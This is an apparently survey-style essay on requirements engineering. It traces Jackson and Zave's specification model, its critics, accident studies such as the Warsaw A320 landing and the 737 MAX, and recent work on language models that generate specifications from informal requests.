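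Dividing the problem into parts does not prevent one of them from being badly worded. Laney's version of the schedule leaves out Jackson's clause that the gate should be shut the rest of the time, so a gate that never closed would satisfy Laney's version.

Jackson argued for leaving all of this until the subproblems are clear. If engineers then have to rework the subproblems substantially to combine them, he took that as a sign that tackling everything at once would have been very difficult. That may be true, but by this reasoning it is hard to see what outcome would count against his advice.

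### Uptake and tests

*A roadmap of problem frames research* (Cox, Hall and Rapanotti, 2005) surveyed the first ten years of work on the method. The first international workshop on problem frames, in 2004, had drawn over 30 people. Researchers had proposed many more frames, including twelve for geographic software and "abuse frames" for security, in which the analyst argues as the attacker and has to find only one way in. But most published examples were small, few universities taught the method, and no software tools supported it. Park's *Agentic Problem Frames* has since applied the approach to AI agents.

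The survey reports one experiment, in which Phalp and Cox (2000) compared how well students and practitioners matched frames to realistic software problems. Participants readily identified problems that fitted a single frame, but not those that needed several. This is a poor result for the method, because Jackson himself says that nearly all real problems need several.

Evidence from industry was mixed. *Deriving requirements from process models via the problem frames approach* (Cox, Phalp and colleagues, 2005) studied an online financial system and found that the problem did not always match the five frames easily, though the diagrams still put the requirements in the right context. Jeary and Phalp thought the five should be enough for web-based business software. Wirfs-Brock and colleagues worked through an email program, relaxing Jackson's insistence on the physical world and treating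 the mail server as the domain to control. That makes the frames easier for programmers to use, but a requirement that covers only the server leaves out whether anyone reads the message.

Seater and Daniel Jackson objected that designers had only a catalogue of frame concerns to help them split a requirement into a specification and assumptions. Their stepwise method, which they applied to the traffic light at roadworks, was meant to give more help. They and Rohit Gheyi later used problem diagrams with engineers at BPTC, a proton therapy centre. According to *Requirement Progression in Problem Frames*, they didn't have time to get full descriptions of every part of the system, and the diagrams helped them decide which questions to ask for a safety case.

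## 1982 to 2015: critics and extensions

Problem frames and the turnstile derivation assume that someone has already stated the requirement and that engineers can already describe the world. Other researchers questioned both assumptions. Some objections are older than Jackson and Zave's account, and others came from people who used it and wanted to repair it.

### Specifications that change during programming

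Around 1980, some computer scientists urged programmers to finish the specification before starting the program. Swartout and Balzer (1982) replied in *On the Inevitable Intertwining of Specification and Implementation* that the two activities have to be mixed.

One reason is that the available technology may impose limits that were missing from the specification. A stack, for example, is a store from which a program always takes the most recently added item, and its specification would normally let it grow without limit. If the programmer keeps the stack in an array, a block of memory of fixed size, the stack has a maximum depth, and the specification has to change to include it. Reusing existing software can also add features to a specification. A programmer who needs a search command for a text editor may reuse a pattern-matching routine that accepts wild cards, which are characters that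 stand for any text. The editor's users then get wild cards, although the original specification did not mention them.

Both changes affect more than the order of work, which the formula K, S ⊢ R leaves open. Each is a decision about the inside of the machine, but it affects users and so changes K as well as S. If the stack holds 1,000 items, the argument that the program serves its users depends on a new assumption about the world, that nobody needs to store 1,001. In the editor, someone who searches for a literal asterisk may get every word in the document, so the requirement that a search finds the text the user typed will hold only if users know which characters are special.

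Swartout and Balzer illustrated their argument with the controller of a package router, a machine like Jackson's parcel sorter. The customer wants each parcel to reach its own bin. But if the switches must not move while a parcel is passing through them, two parcels that arrive close together will go the same way even if their labels differ. The customer has to either accept some misrouted parcels or pay for another design, and probably would not have foreseen that choice before someone designed the switches.

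Richard Taylor, a software researcher at the University of California, Irvine, went further in a set of slides (Taylor, 2001). He suggested that it may be impossible to do a good job on requirements until the architecture, the overall division of the system into parts, has been worked out. This could explain why many teams write their requirements after the fact, if at all, which is usually blamed on bad engineering, poor discipline, weak mathematics or lack of time. He thought abstract requirements might work on small problems, either because people can think of many solutions quickly or because there are only a few. Jackson and Zave's own examples fit his suggestion, since the zoo had bought its turnstile before the derivation began and the hospital already had a sensor and a buzzer.

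### Twin Peaks

Bashar Nuseibeh of the Open University accepted that specification and implementation are intertwined. In *Weaving together requirements and architecture* (2001), he observed that teams that start from requirements tend to freeze them in a document too early, while teams that start from an architecture restrict their users and then resist foreseeable changes. On industrial projects, he and his colleagues had been using a different model, which they informally called Twin Peaks because it gives requirements and architecture equal status. Developers write rough versions of both, then repeatedly use each to revise the other in increasing detail.

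He expected this to help with three problems that the software engineer Barry Boehm had identified. Users often recognise what they want only when they see it, many projects consist largely of choosing among packages already on sale, and circumstances change quickly.

Suppose the hospital from the earlier example looks at what is on the market before it settles its requirements, and finds a heart monitor that calls a nurse's pager. The hospital can still require that a nurse receives a warning, but instead of assuming that a nurse is always within earshot, it has to assume that nurses carry their pagers and keep them charged. Looking at this solution also leads to a new requirement, because the hospital must decide which nurse the monitor should call, which it didn't have to do with a buzzer.

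In Nuseibeh's model, developers work on requirements and designs at the same time but keep the structure of the problem separate from the structure of the solution. He thought it essential to structure the problem as early as possible, using Jackson's problem frames. He conceded that existing architectures influence how developers see a problem, so they might have to work backwards from existing designs to find some of the frames.

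An older reply puts less weight on the order of work. Berry and Wing (1984) compared teams that write a specification and then implement it with teams that build a prototype and then implement it. Both methods had produced good software. In both, the team is thinking the problem through carefully for the second time when it writes the final program, and Berry and Wing proposed that this might matter more than anything else about the methods. If so, a specification could be well worth writing even if half of it changes later.

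None of this is supported by measurements. Nuseibeh appealed to experience, and said that Twin Peaks described much of what developers already did but did not acknowledge. *Motivation and Objectives*, a page for a 2014 workshop on the model at the Rochester Institute of Technology, still listed significant challenges, including the well-documented tendency of architectures to degrade as systems evolve.

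### The goal behind the requirement

A customer can usually explain why they want a requirement met, and the explanation may show that the requirement is wrong. In the early 1990s van Lamsweerde and his colleagues were developing KAOS, a method that places requirements in a hierarchy of goals. Achieving a goal usually takes several agents, which may be people, devices or programs. Engineers split each goal into smaller ones until each can be assigned to a single agent. The goals assigned to the software are its specification, and those assigned to people are called expectations.

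Van Lamsweerde's handbrake requirement, that the brake releases itself when the motor is revving up, has a goal above it. The brake should be released exactly when the driver wants to start. Three statements together yield that goal:

- The brake is released exactly when the motor is revving up.
- The motor is revving up exactly when the driver is pressing the accelerator.
- The driver presses the accelerator exactly when he or she wants to start.

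The controller releases the brake when the motor revs, as long as the sensor and the actuator work. The statements about the accelerator are assumptions about motors and drivers, and the controller cannot make them true.

To question such statements, van Lamsweerde and Emmanuel Letier developed obstacle analysis, published in 2000. On the handbrake, van Lamsweerde applies it as follows:

1. Pick a statement that might be false, such as "the motor is revving up exactly when the driver is pressing the accelerator".
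2. Negate it. One way for it to be false is that the motor revs up while nobody is touching the pedal.
3. Look for facts about the world that would make the negation true. A car's motor revs up when the air conditioner starts. If a cause is too general to assess, look for its own causes in the same way.
4. Ask people who know the domain how likely each cause is and how much harm it would do. An air conditioner is very likely to start on a hot summer day, and the result is critical.
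5. Weaken the statement, replace it, or add a requirement that limits the damage.

If the car is on a slope with the motor idling and the driver is leaning over to the back seat, the air conditioner can start and make the motor rev up. The brake then releases and the car rolls away. The controller has met both its specification and the requirement, because the brake released when the motor revved up. An engineer who started from that requirement and checked K, S ⊢ R would have found nothing wrong as long as the sensor and the actuator worked. The false assumption is in the step between the requirement and the goal above it.

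Van Lamsweerde offers two repairs. The first weakens the statement so that the brake is released exactly when the motor is revving up and the air conditioning is not the cause. His formula writes the second condition as "Not AirCo". If a programmer takes that to mean the air conditioning is switched off, the brake will stay on when a driver tries to set off with the air conditioning running. The controller also needs a new input about the air conditioner. The second repair provides a button or a voice command, so that the controller no longer infers the driver's wishes from the motor. That seems the better choice, though it gives up some of the automation.

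Jackson had advised engineers to describe only the subject matter of the problem. By that rule, the designer of a handbrake controller could reasonably leave out the air conditioning. Van Lamsweerde uses this example to show that the scope is harder to define than it looks.

The method depends on what the participants know. If none of them knows that an air conditioner affects the motor, step 3 produces nothing, much as nobody at Thule thought of the moon. *HiddenLens* (2026), part of a newer line of work that uses language models to search for unstated assumptions, discusses vague words in requirements, which different people read differently. The air conditioner is another kind of omission, which rewording would not have revealed.

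### The world as it is and the world as it will be

Van Lamsweerde argues that engineers have to study two versions of the world. He calls the part of the world with the problem, before anyone builds the machine, the world-as-is. The world-to-be is the same part with the machine at work in it. He adds that the world-to-be usually has new components and rules.

In the world-as-is, the driver releases the handbrake by hand. Air conditioners rev up motors, but this has no effect on the brake, so an engineer who asked drivers about their handbrakes would probably never hear of it. The fact is true in both worlds but matters only in the world-to-be. Jackson's rule that domain assumptions must hold with the machine installed would not have caught the problem, because nobody had written this fact down.

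There are also several possible worlds-to-be, one for each machine that engineers might build. A voice command relies on passengers not saying the same words by chance, and a button relies on the driver not leaning on it. K therefore depends on the choice of machine, and engineers can't complete it before they have at least a rough design. This supports Nuseibeh's case for working on requirements and architecture together. Drivers will also get used to the machine they receive and may then want something different, so van Lamsweerde allows for later versions of the world.

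Van Lamsweerde distinguishes domain properties in K, which follow from natural laws, from domain hypotheses, such as the assumption that nobody uses a handbrake below −50 degrees. Hypotheses and expectations are more open to question than properties. But he suspects that a supposed property, that an aeroplane's wheels turn if and only if it is moving along the runway, contributed to a serious landing incident at Warsaw.

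Expectations also raise the question of why people would meet them. Eric Yu's i* framework represents people, organisations and machines as actors that have their own goals and depend on one another. Yu's *Agent-Oriented Modeling for the Age of AI* gives the example of a wellness app that involves a user, a physician and an insurer. Each will judge whether the proposed arrangement benefits them. For instance, an insurer may reward users for avoiding expensive procedures, which may give a user a reason to keep a symptom out of the app. An engineer who only writes "users record their symptoms" in K has nowhere to note that reason.

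### Preferences and partial satisfaction

The goals discussed so far are either true or false, but customers also tell engineers that they prefer one outcome to another, or that something would be nice to have. In *Revisiting the Core Ontology and Problem in Requirements Engineering*, Jureta, Mylopoulos and Faulkner (2008) argued that Zave and Jackson's scheme was incomplete because it did not cover all the basic kinds of concern that customers express. The longer journal version, *A core ontology for requirements*, lists these as beliefs, desires, intentions and evaluations. Domain assumptions and requirements can express beliefs and desires, but the formula K, S ⊢ R has no place for an evaluation.

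Jureta, Borgida and colleagues, in *Techne*, built a notation on this work. Besides goals and domain assumptions, it has tasks (what someone will do), quality constraints and softgoals. A quality constraint sets a measurable limit, such as that an online player delivers music at 128 kilobits per second or more. A softgoal concerns a quality without a sharp boundary, such as satisfactory sound. Engineers mark some of these as mandatory or optional, and record which ones the customer prefers to others. They restate the requirements problem like this:

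> Find tasks and domain assumptions that satisfy all the mandatory goals and quality constraints and, ideally, some of the optional or preferred ones.

In their example, the customer requires at least 128 kilobits per second, would prefer 256, and wants little buffering before the music starts. The high bitrate conflicts with the short wait. Suppose the engineers take "little buffering" to mean a wait of under two seconds and treat it as optional. Four designs might then compare as follows.

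| Design | At least 128 kb/s (mandatory) | At least 256 kb/s (preferred) | Starts within 2 seconds (optional) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 kb/s, 1-second wait | No | No | Yes | Not admissible |
| 128 kb/s, 5-second wait | Yes | No | No | Admissible, but not a solution |
| 128 kb/s, 1-second wait | Yes | No | Yes | Solution |
| 256 kb/s, 5-second wait | Yes | Yes | No | Solution |

With the original formula, an engineer has to decide which wishes go into R. If R contains only the mandatory bitrate, the three designs that reach it count as equally good. If R contains all three wishes, no design satisfies it. Either way, the formula doesn't help the customer choose between better sound and a shorter wait. Techne doesn't make that choice either. Jureta and colleagues stop at a comparison table and leave the decision to people.

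They also changed the logic. In classical logic, a proved conclusion still holds when premises are added, but in requirements work an engineer may conclude that 128 kilobits per second is satisfactory and then learn that most customers use expensive headphones. In Techne, engineers can withdraw a conclusion when they learn something new, and a contradiction in the model does not make every conclusion follow. The consistency condition of 1997 applies at the end of the work, while Techne is meant for the early stages, when customers are still contradicting one another.

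The 1997 conditions require someone to check a domain assumption, but in Techne it is only a condition that people believe to hold. One of the Techne examples shows why this matters. The owners want revenue from the player, and plan to keep it free and show text advertisements targeted by user profile. The domain assumption that these measures will bring in revenue is probably the most doubtful statement in the model.

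Zave herself had remarked in 1997 that many requirements are not absolute. A requirement may, for example, have to hold in 95 per cent of cases. Van Lamsweerde says that such requirements make satisfaction arguments much more complicated and that engineers have little support for handling them. Still, the strict formula is some help here. If K and S together imply R, then R can fail only when S or some statement in K fails, so

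P(R fails) ≤ P(S fails) + P(K₁ fails) + P(K₂ fails) + …

where P is a probability and K₁, K₂ and so on are the separate statements in K. Take the occasions on which a patient's heart stops. Suppose that the sound stays above the threshold in 1 per cent of them, that no nurse is within earshot in 5 per cent, and that the monitor is faulty in 0.1 per cent. The warning then fails in at most 6.1 per cent, whether or not these failures tend to occur together. The figure is only as good as the argument behind it. If the engineers forgot to assume that the nurse notices the buzzer, the sum leaves out what may be its largest term.

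Jureta's *What Happens to Intentional Concepts in Requirements Engineering* (2017) starts from the premise that nobody can know accurately what another person wants or believes. He concluded that requirements which claim to record people's desires are of low quality, and admitted that some of his earlier work had suffered from treating requirements as such records.

### Whether there are requirements to find

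Paul Ralph, then at Lancaster University, had observed or taken part in at least three software projects that produced no meaningful requirements. The statements labeled as requirements were goals, design decisions, or items from to-do and wish lists. *The Illusion of Requirements in Software Development* (Ralph, 2013) gives an argument for why this might be common.

Ralph defines a requirement as a feature that a design must have in order to achieve a goal. Suppose that n designs would achieve it and that F₁ to Fₙ are their sets of features. If any of these designs lacks a feature, the feature isn't necessary. The requirements are therefore the features that all the designs share:

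R = F₁ ∩ F₂ ∩ … ∩ Fₙ

This set may be empty. A company that wants to shorten its employees' working hours could buy them better software or hire more people, and these have almost nothing in common. Even if the known designs share some features, a design that nobody has thought of may lack them. Ralph imagines a company that wants to protect its network against malware and writes a specification for a sophisticated antivirus system. At the review, someone asks why the company doesn't just switch to Mac OS or Linux, which shows that the "requirements" were features of one solution.

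He thinks the word "requirement" itself does harm, because people who hear it assume the thing is compulsory and stop looking for alternatives. He infers this from research on anchoring and on designers' fixation, and reports no experiment of his own. He also rejects conditional requirements, such as "given that it is a website, it must comply with HTML5", because almost any design decision could be turned into a requirement this way. He allows, however, that a credible informant can sometimes settle the matter, for example by reporting that the board will never approve a product that doesn't work on an iPhone. *The Dangerous Dogmas of Software Engineering* (2018) is less cautious and holds that research on creativity in requirements work actually shows that most "requirements" are design decisions.

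I think Ralph's argument, when applied to Jackson and Zave, depends on his unusual definition, though he says it does not, because what he calls a goal, an optative statement about a change in the environment, is almost exactly what they call a requirement. His three projects had goals, so by Jackson and Zave's definition they may well have had requirements. The antivirus system and the switch to Linux are two specifications for one requirement, that malware does no damage to the company's network. Each needs its own domain assumptions; for example, the switch assumes that employees can do their work on Linux.

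The two arguments also differ in what engineers must show about a design. Ralph's requirements are necessary features, and nobody can prove a feature necessary without knowing every possible design. Under K, S ⊢ R, a specification only has to be sufficient, which engineers can show for one design without knowing the others.

Ralph's point also applies to the goal of protecting the network, though. The company presumably has a further reason for that goal, such as keeping its customers' records private, and it might do that by storing fewer records. Jackson and Zave stop this regress, as they did for the zoo, by choosing which phenomena to describe, so their requirement is something people decide on. Their turnstile specification is also conditional in the way Ralph dislikes, since it suits only that particular turnstile.

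### What remains of the account

The challenges weaken the five conditions set out in 1997 for deciding that requirements work is finished, but none of them undermines K, S ⊢ R as a relation between three descriptions.

If programming changes S, engineers have to meet the conditions again. The reference model of 2000 limits this work, because a buyer who writes a new S has to recheck only Formulas 4 and 5. A new architecture may also change K, and then someone has to return to the ward to check it.

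Requiring every statement in K to be true is too strict for statements about people, who comply only some of the time. It is also too narrow for the handbrake case, where the false statement belonged to an argument that nobody had written down. Obstacle analysis assesses how likely and how harmful a failure would be, and van Lamsweerde applies the same satisfaction argument at every level of his tree.

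The formula doesn't cover preferences, so engineers need another way to choose between adequate designs. They still need the formula to find out which designs are adequate. For example, entering "yes" under 128 kilobits per second in the table requires an assumption about the listener's internet connection.

The condition most undermined is that the customer agrees R expresses everything they want from the project. Customers can base that agreement only on solutions they have seen or imagined, and a prototype or a question about Linux may change their minds.

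## 1993 to 2020: accidents and error studies

Jackson and Zave explain how a machine can meet its specification and still fail the people who rely on it, but not how often this happens. Evidence on that comes from investigations of single accidents and studies that sort large collections of errors by cause.

### The Warsaw landing

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 from Frankfurt landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment 90 metres further on. Two of the 70 people on board died. The pilot had tried the wheel brakes as soon as the first wheels touched down, but they didn't work. The aircraft's automatic systems also blocked the ground spoilers and reverse thrust for about nine seconds.

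Ground spoilers are panels that rise from the wings after touchdown and destroy lift, so that the aircraft's weight presses on its wheels. Reverse thrust directs the engines' force forwards to slow the aircraft, and is very dangerous in flight. The A320 therefore made both depend on signals from the main landing gear, which has a left and a right leg. The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) gives these conditions:

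| Device | What had to be true before it would work |
|---|---|
| Ground spoilers | The shock absorbers on both main legs are under compression, or the wheels on both main legs are turning faster than 72 knots |
| Reverse thrust | The shock absorbers on both main legs are under compression |
| Wheel brakes | The wheels on both main legs are turning faster than 80 per cent of a reference speed that the braking computer calculates |

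A shock absorber compresses only under a load of at least 6,300 kg. The flight recorder shows what happened on the 2,800-metre runway:

| Seconds after first contact | Metres from start of runway | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 770 | Right main leg touches down at a ground speed of 170 knots |
| 3 | 1,028 | Nose wheel touches down |
| 4 | 1,113 | Pilots have selected full reverse thrust |
| 9 | 1,525 | Recorder shows the left main leg on the ground |
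| 11 | 1,680 | Spoilers are fully out |
| 14 | 1,900 | Reverse thrust reaches full power |
| 31 | 2,800 | Aircraft leaves the runway |

The left wheels may have touched the runway earlier, since the report also describes contact too light to compress the left leg enough for the computer to register a landing.

The commission did not write out an argument from specification to requirement, but its findings supply most of the parts. For reverse thrust, with the requirement roughly as Easterbrook words it, the argument is:

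- R: the pilot can use reverse thrust when the aircraft is moving on the runway, and at no other time.
- S: when the pilot selects reverse thrust, it deploys if the switches on both main legs signal compression, and not otherwise.
- K₁: if both switches signal compression, the aircraft is moving on the runway.
- K₂: if the aircraft is moving on the runway, both switches signal compression.

S and K₁ together keep reverse thrust off in flight, and S and K₂ make it available after landing. At Warsaw, S and K₁ held throughout, but K₂ was false for nine seconds, during which the aircraft covered 755 metres. The commission classed the aircraft as serviceable, although three of its four main tyres were considerably worn. The wear could have made them more likely to slide on the wet runway. The commission also found that the crew had no way to override the lock in an emergency.

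Leyman (1996), a former British Aerospace chief engineer who had worked on the A320's landing gear, estimated the forces involved in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*. At 152 knots, the wings were still carrying 51.5 tonnes of an aircraft that weighed about 59, so only about 7 tonnes rested on the wheels. Compressing both shock absorbers takes at least 12.6 tonnes. A defender of the design could therefore argue that the aircraft had not really landed. Whether it was "on the runway" depends on the designation, in Jackson and Zave's sense, that someone gives the phrase. But the pilots needed to slow down in either case, and the condition for raising the spoilers was partly circular, because spoilers put weight on the wheels but could not rise until the wheels were already carrying weight or turning fast enough.

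Leyman calculated that the logic would work at up to 23 knots above the normal approach speed. Lufthansa's manual let pilots add up to 20 knots if they expected windshear, a sudden change in the wind, which left a margin of 3 knots. Airbus's manual let them add 15. The aircraft was about 29 knots too fast as it descended through 50 feet. K₂ therefore depended on how pilots flew, which made it partly an expectation in van Lamsweerde's sense.

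### The crew, the weather and the textbooks

The official cause of the accident is "incorrect decisions and actions of the flight crew" after a warning of windshear. The commission mentions the design of the braking systems and gaps in the manual's advice on landing distances only as factors that also affected the crew's actions.

The crew had extra speed because another aircraft had reported windshear. The tower told them the wind was coming from ahead and to the right, but its data were out of date. By the time they landed, a weather front had brought a tailwind of about 18 knots, above their limit of 10. The cockpit instruments showed the tailwind, but the crew did not act on it. They banked right against the crosswind, so one leg touched down alone, and they wrongly believed both legs were on the ground. The commission held that they could still have abandoned the landing.

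Leyman also estimated how far from the start of the runway the aircraft would have stopped if one factor had been different. He put the available length at 2,830 metres.

| Single change | Stopping point (metres) |
|---|---|
| None | 3,160 |
| Airspeed 20 knots above normal at 50 feet, instead of 29 | 2,700 |
| Braking systems start once one main leg and the nose wheel are down | 2,745 |
| Ordinary wet-runway grip, with no sliding on a film of water | 2,910 |
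| Tailwind at the 10-knot limit | 2,955 |
| No long float before touchdown | 3,035 |

By Leyman's figures, correcting either the spoilers' logic or the pilots' speed alone would probably have kept the aircraft on the runway, so both the false assumption in the logic and the speed mattered. The distances are approximate, because he based some of the values on his own experience and his description of the logic differs from the commission's. He concluded that it was not worthwhile to single out one cause.

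Textbook versions simplify the accident. Easterbrook uses it to illustrate an argument he credits to Jackson. In his version, sensors detect whether the wheels are turning, and the false assumption is that wheels turn if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway. Van Lamsweerde suspected the same assumption. But according to the commission, reverse thrust depended on the shock absorbers, not on the wheels' rotation. Turning wheels were an alternative condition for the spoilers and the only one for the brakes. Easterbrook's footnote says that several factors contributed. The corrected example still has the structure he describes, because the machine used a signal from the landing gear to stand for a fact about the aircraft, and the signal did not match the fact.

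### The Boeing 737 MAX

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019. The two accidents killed 346 people. In both, a program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because one sensor gave a falsely high reading of the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air.

Boeing had added MCAS to make the aircraft handle acceptably at high angles of attack. In the version that crashed, the program relied on a single sensor. If the flaps were up, the autopilot was off and the sensor's reading was too high, MCAS moved the stabiliser, the horizontal surface on the tail, so that the nose went down. If the pilots corrected this with the switches on their control columns and the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds after they stopped. The program did what its designers had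 specified, and the argument that this was safe depended on two assumptions about the world:

- K₁: a high reading from the sensor means that the angle of attack is high.
- K₂: if MCAS moves the stabiliser when it should not, the pilots will quickly recognise the problem and counteract it.

K₂ was meant to cover failures of K₁, since sensors were known to fail. The US National Transportation Safety Board examined K₂ in a 2019 report, *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance*. Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabiliser, but had not simulated the sensor failure that could cause the movement. On the accident flights, a faulty sensor also set off a stall warning that shook the control column and produced alerts about airspeed and altitude, so the pilots had to work out which of several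 problems to deal with first.

According to the final report of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020), Boeing assumed that pilots would react to an unwanted MCAS activation within four seconds. The report also describes a 2012 simulator session in which one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and called the result catastrophic. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (2019), in its final report on the Lion Air flight, found that Boeing's assumptions about crews were consistent with industry guidelines but incorrect.

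Jackson had thought that engineers could usually assume correct behaviour from pilots, because pilots almost always follow procedure. The crashes show a limit to this assumption. A procedure for a runaway stabiliser existed, but a crew can follow it only after working out that it applies, and Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Engineers can't estimate how long pilots will take to diagnose a problem just from knowing that they are disciplined. An engineer doing obstacle analysis would have negated K₂ and looked for causes, and a cockpit full of alerts caused by the same sensor is a fairly obvious candidate.

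The 737 MAX is better evidence for Jackson and Zave's account than the Warsaw accident is. The Warsaw assumption K₂ is a reconstruction, and the official report doesn't say whether anyone at Airbus had written it down. Before the first 737 MAX crash, Boeing had recorded its assumption about pilots and used it to judge how serious an MCAS failure would be.

### Counting errors

Accidents like these may be unusual. In *Analyzing Software Requirements Errors in Safety-Critical, Embedded Systems*, Robyn Lutz (1993) studied all 387 software errors that testers had reported while integrating and testing two NASA spacecraft, 134 from Voyager and 253 from Galileo. For each, she recorded the fault in the program, the human mistake behind it and the weakness in the development process that allowed the mistake. She also separated errors that could endanger the spacecraft from the rest.

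The dangerous errors came most often from differences between the written requirements and what the spacecraft needed to work, and from misunderstandings of the software's interfaces with the rest of the system. Coding mistakes confined to one part of a program were rare. A program that meets incorrect requirements is close to what Jackson and Zave describe, and many of the interface errors probably involved a false belief about something outside the program.

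However, the sample favours this result because programmers had already tested each part by itself, which removes most coding mistakes before integration. The sample also leaves out errors that testing could not reveal, such as a false belief about conditions in space that the testers also held. Lutz's categories don't separate false domain assumptions from badly stated requirements, so her study can't show how common each one is.

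Other counts of requirements errors vary widely. In *Questioning the Role of Requirements Engineering*, Johnson and Holloway compare two studies of bug reports. Otto Vinter analysed more than 1,000 reports from seven projects on software built into devices, and traced 24 per cent to requirements. Boris Beizer traced only 8 per cent to requirements in more than 16,000 reports from projects funded by the US government. Johnson and Holloway doubt that government projects were three times better at requirements. They attribute the difference to the classification schemes, since Vinter used nine broad categories and Beizer used several dozen. With fewer categories, a bug that is hard to classify is more likely to be counted under "requirements".

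In Vinter's breakdown of the requirements bugs, misunderstandings, usually disagreements over how to interpret a requirement, made up 48 per cent, changed requirements 27 per cent and missing constraints 19 per cent. None of these categories is specifically for false beliefs about the world, though some of the bugs may have involved them.

*The Requirements Iceberg and Various Icepicks Chipping at It*, a set of lecture slides by Berry, gives much higher figures. It cites Barry Boehm and others for the claim that 65 to 75 per cent of all errors trace back to requirements and design. That figure combines two phases, so it doesn't show how many errors began with requirements. Another figure in the slides, 70 to 85 per cent, is a share of project costs and includes the cost of new requirements, which are not errors.

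The highest figure comes from Ladkin, who wrote in 1998 that over 90 per cent of failures in safety-critical systems are requirements errors. Johnson and Holloway quote his source as "a JPL study that has become folklore". He may have meant Lutz's paper, since she did her research at JPL, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. If so, the claim had changed a good deal in the retelling, because she counted errors that testers found, not failures of working systems.

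*Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering* is a survey of practitioners, repeated in several countries. Méndez Fernández, Wagner and colleagues (2017) reported answers from 228 companies in ten countries. From a list of 21 problems drawn from earlier research, respondents picked those they considered most critical and described the causes and effects. Incomplete or hidden requirements were the most common choice, picked by nearly half, followed by poor communication between the project team and the customer.

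These answers support the part of the account about R, that customers often don't state everything they want, as in Smith's refrigerator example. The survey provides much less evidence about K, since people can't report an assumption that nobody has noticed. Its results are also opinions, and a developer blamed for a failed project has a reason to say the requirements were incomplete.

### The problem of hindsight

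Johnson and Holloway argue that investigators show a kind of hindsight bias. After a failure, it seems that the engineers must have missed a requirement, because they would have fixed the problem if they had known about it. By that reasoning, every failure is evidence of bad requirements work.

Their main example is an engine that shut down on a Boeing 717 shortly after take-off from Launceston, Australia, in October 2002. The crew landed safely on the other engine. The computer that controlled the failed engine had two redundant channels, and both had stopped working. In one channel, some unused memory had changed from ones to zeros, so a routine memory check failed. In the other, solder joints had cracked.

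This failure involved a false assumption that the unused memory would keep its contents, and the manufacturer changed the software to fill that memory with zeros. The more important problem was that heating and cooling could damage both channels of an engine's controller, because they used the same type of resistor. About three weeks later, the same aircraft's other engine lost power, and inspectors found cracked solder joints in both channels of its controller.

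"The solder joints will last" would be a false domain assumption if the circuit board counted as part of the environment, but in the reference model of 2000 the board belongs to the programming platform, which is the seller's responsibility. If analysts can move the boundary of the machine after an accident, they can turn almost any hardware failure into a false assumption, so a count of false assumptions is meaningful only if they fix the boundary beforehand.

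Experts who agree on the facts of an accident may still classify it differently. Ladkin (1996) describes an argument over an X-31, a research aircraft that crashed in California in January 1995 after ice blocked the tube that measured its airspeed. One participant blamed a software bug, then a design error, and suspected inadequate requirements. Another replied that the flight computer had done what its designers intended. Mary Shafer, an engineer at the NASA centre responsible for the flight, called it an operational mishap. The team had deliberately left out a heater for the tube and had planned to avoid icing conditions, but the aircraft flew into them anyway.

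In Jackson and Zave's terms, the X-31 team relied on the assumption that the aircraft would never fly in icing conditions, and the assumption failed. This description is compatible with Shafer's. It also shows that even after an assumption is written down, somebody has to make sure it remains true during each flight.

Ladkin's own approach was to list every relevant event and decision at Warsaw and connect each one to its causes. In his graph, an event can have several causes, and something counts as a cause if the event would not have happened without it. He criticised the official report for leaving out the state of the runway, the inaccurate wind report and the position of the embankment. In the graph, a false domain assumption is one cause among many, which agrees with Leyman's figures. But an engineer can't work out from the graph how much attention to give to assumptions compared with,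 say, pilot training.

Hindsight is less of a problem if investigators check whether the machine met a specification that existed before the accident, and whether somebody was already relying on the assumption that failed. Boeing's assumption about reaction times and the X-31 team's assumption about ice pass both tests. The Warsaw landing passes the first, but the evidence for the second is only indirect. The logic would have made no sense unless its designers expected the shock absorbers to compress soon after touchdown.

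Neither test shows how often such failures happen. Investigators study flights that end badly, and nobody counted the A320 landings on which the shock absorbers compressed late but the runway was long enough. To measure the frequency, researchers would need to collect every failure of a group of systems over some period, and two or more people would need to sort the failures independently into faults in the machine, wrong requirements and false assumptions. Johnson and Holloway point out that analysts often disagree when they classify errors, so researchers would also need to report how often the sorters agreed.

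## 2022 to 2026: language models that write specifications from plain requests

The engineers in the accident studies worked from specifications that people had written, but someone who asks a language model for a program often writes a single sentence and leaves the model to decide everything else. Since 2022, several groups have tried to make the model also write a specification that the user can approve and a program can check the code against. *Intent Formalization* (2026), by the Microsoft researcher Shuvendu Lahiri, argues for this approach. It defines intent formalization as the automatic translation of what a user informally wants into specifications that a program can check.

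His example is the request "given a list of integers, remove duplicates". For the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], the user might want [1, 2, 3, 4], which keeps one copy of each number, or [1, 3, 4], which keeps only the numbers that never repeated. A model typically writes code for the first reading without asking. The code runs, so a user who wanted the second reading and doesn't inspect the result may not notice the mistake.

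### From a single test to a complete specification

Lahiri distinguishes four kinds of specification, which cover more and more of a program's behaviour:

| Kind | Example | How a tool uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Test | For [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], the output is [1, 3, 4] | Runs the program on that input |
| Code contract | Every number in the output occurs exactly once in the input, and every such number is in the output | Evaluates the condition whenever the program runs |
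| Logical contract | The same condition, in a language made for proofs | Proves it for every possible list |
| Domain-specific language | A full description of a data format | Generates the program from the description |

All four describe what a program does, so in Jackson and Zave's terms they are specifications (S) or parts of one. Suppose the numbers in the list identify customers, and the user wants to send each customer one letter. The program should then keep one copy of each number, but meeting the requirement (R) also depends on a domain assumption (K), that no customer has two numbers. If some customers have registered twice, they may still get two letters, even if the program has been proved to remove repeated numbers.

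A generated specification can also be too weak. The code contract in the table, which Lahiri gives for the second reading, accepts the output [1, 1, 3, 4]. It counts how often each number occurs in the input but not how often it occurs in the output, so a program that added duplicates could pass.

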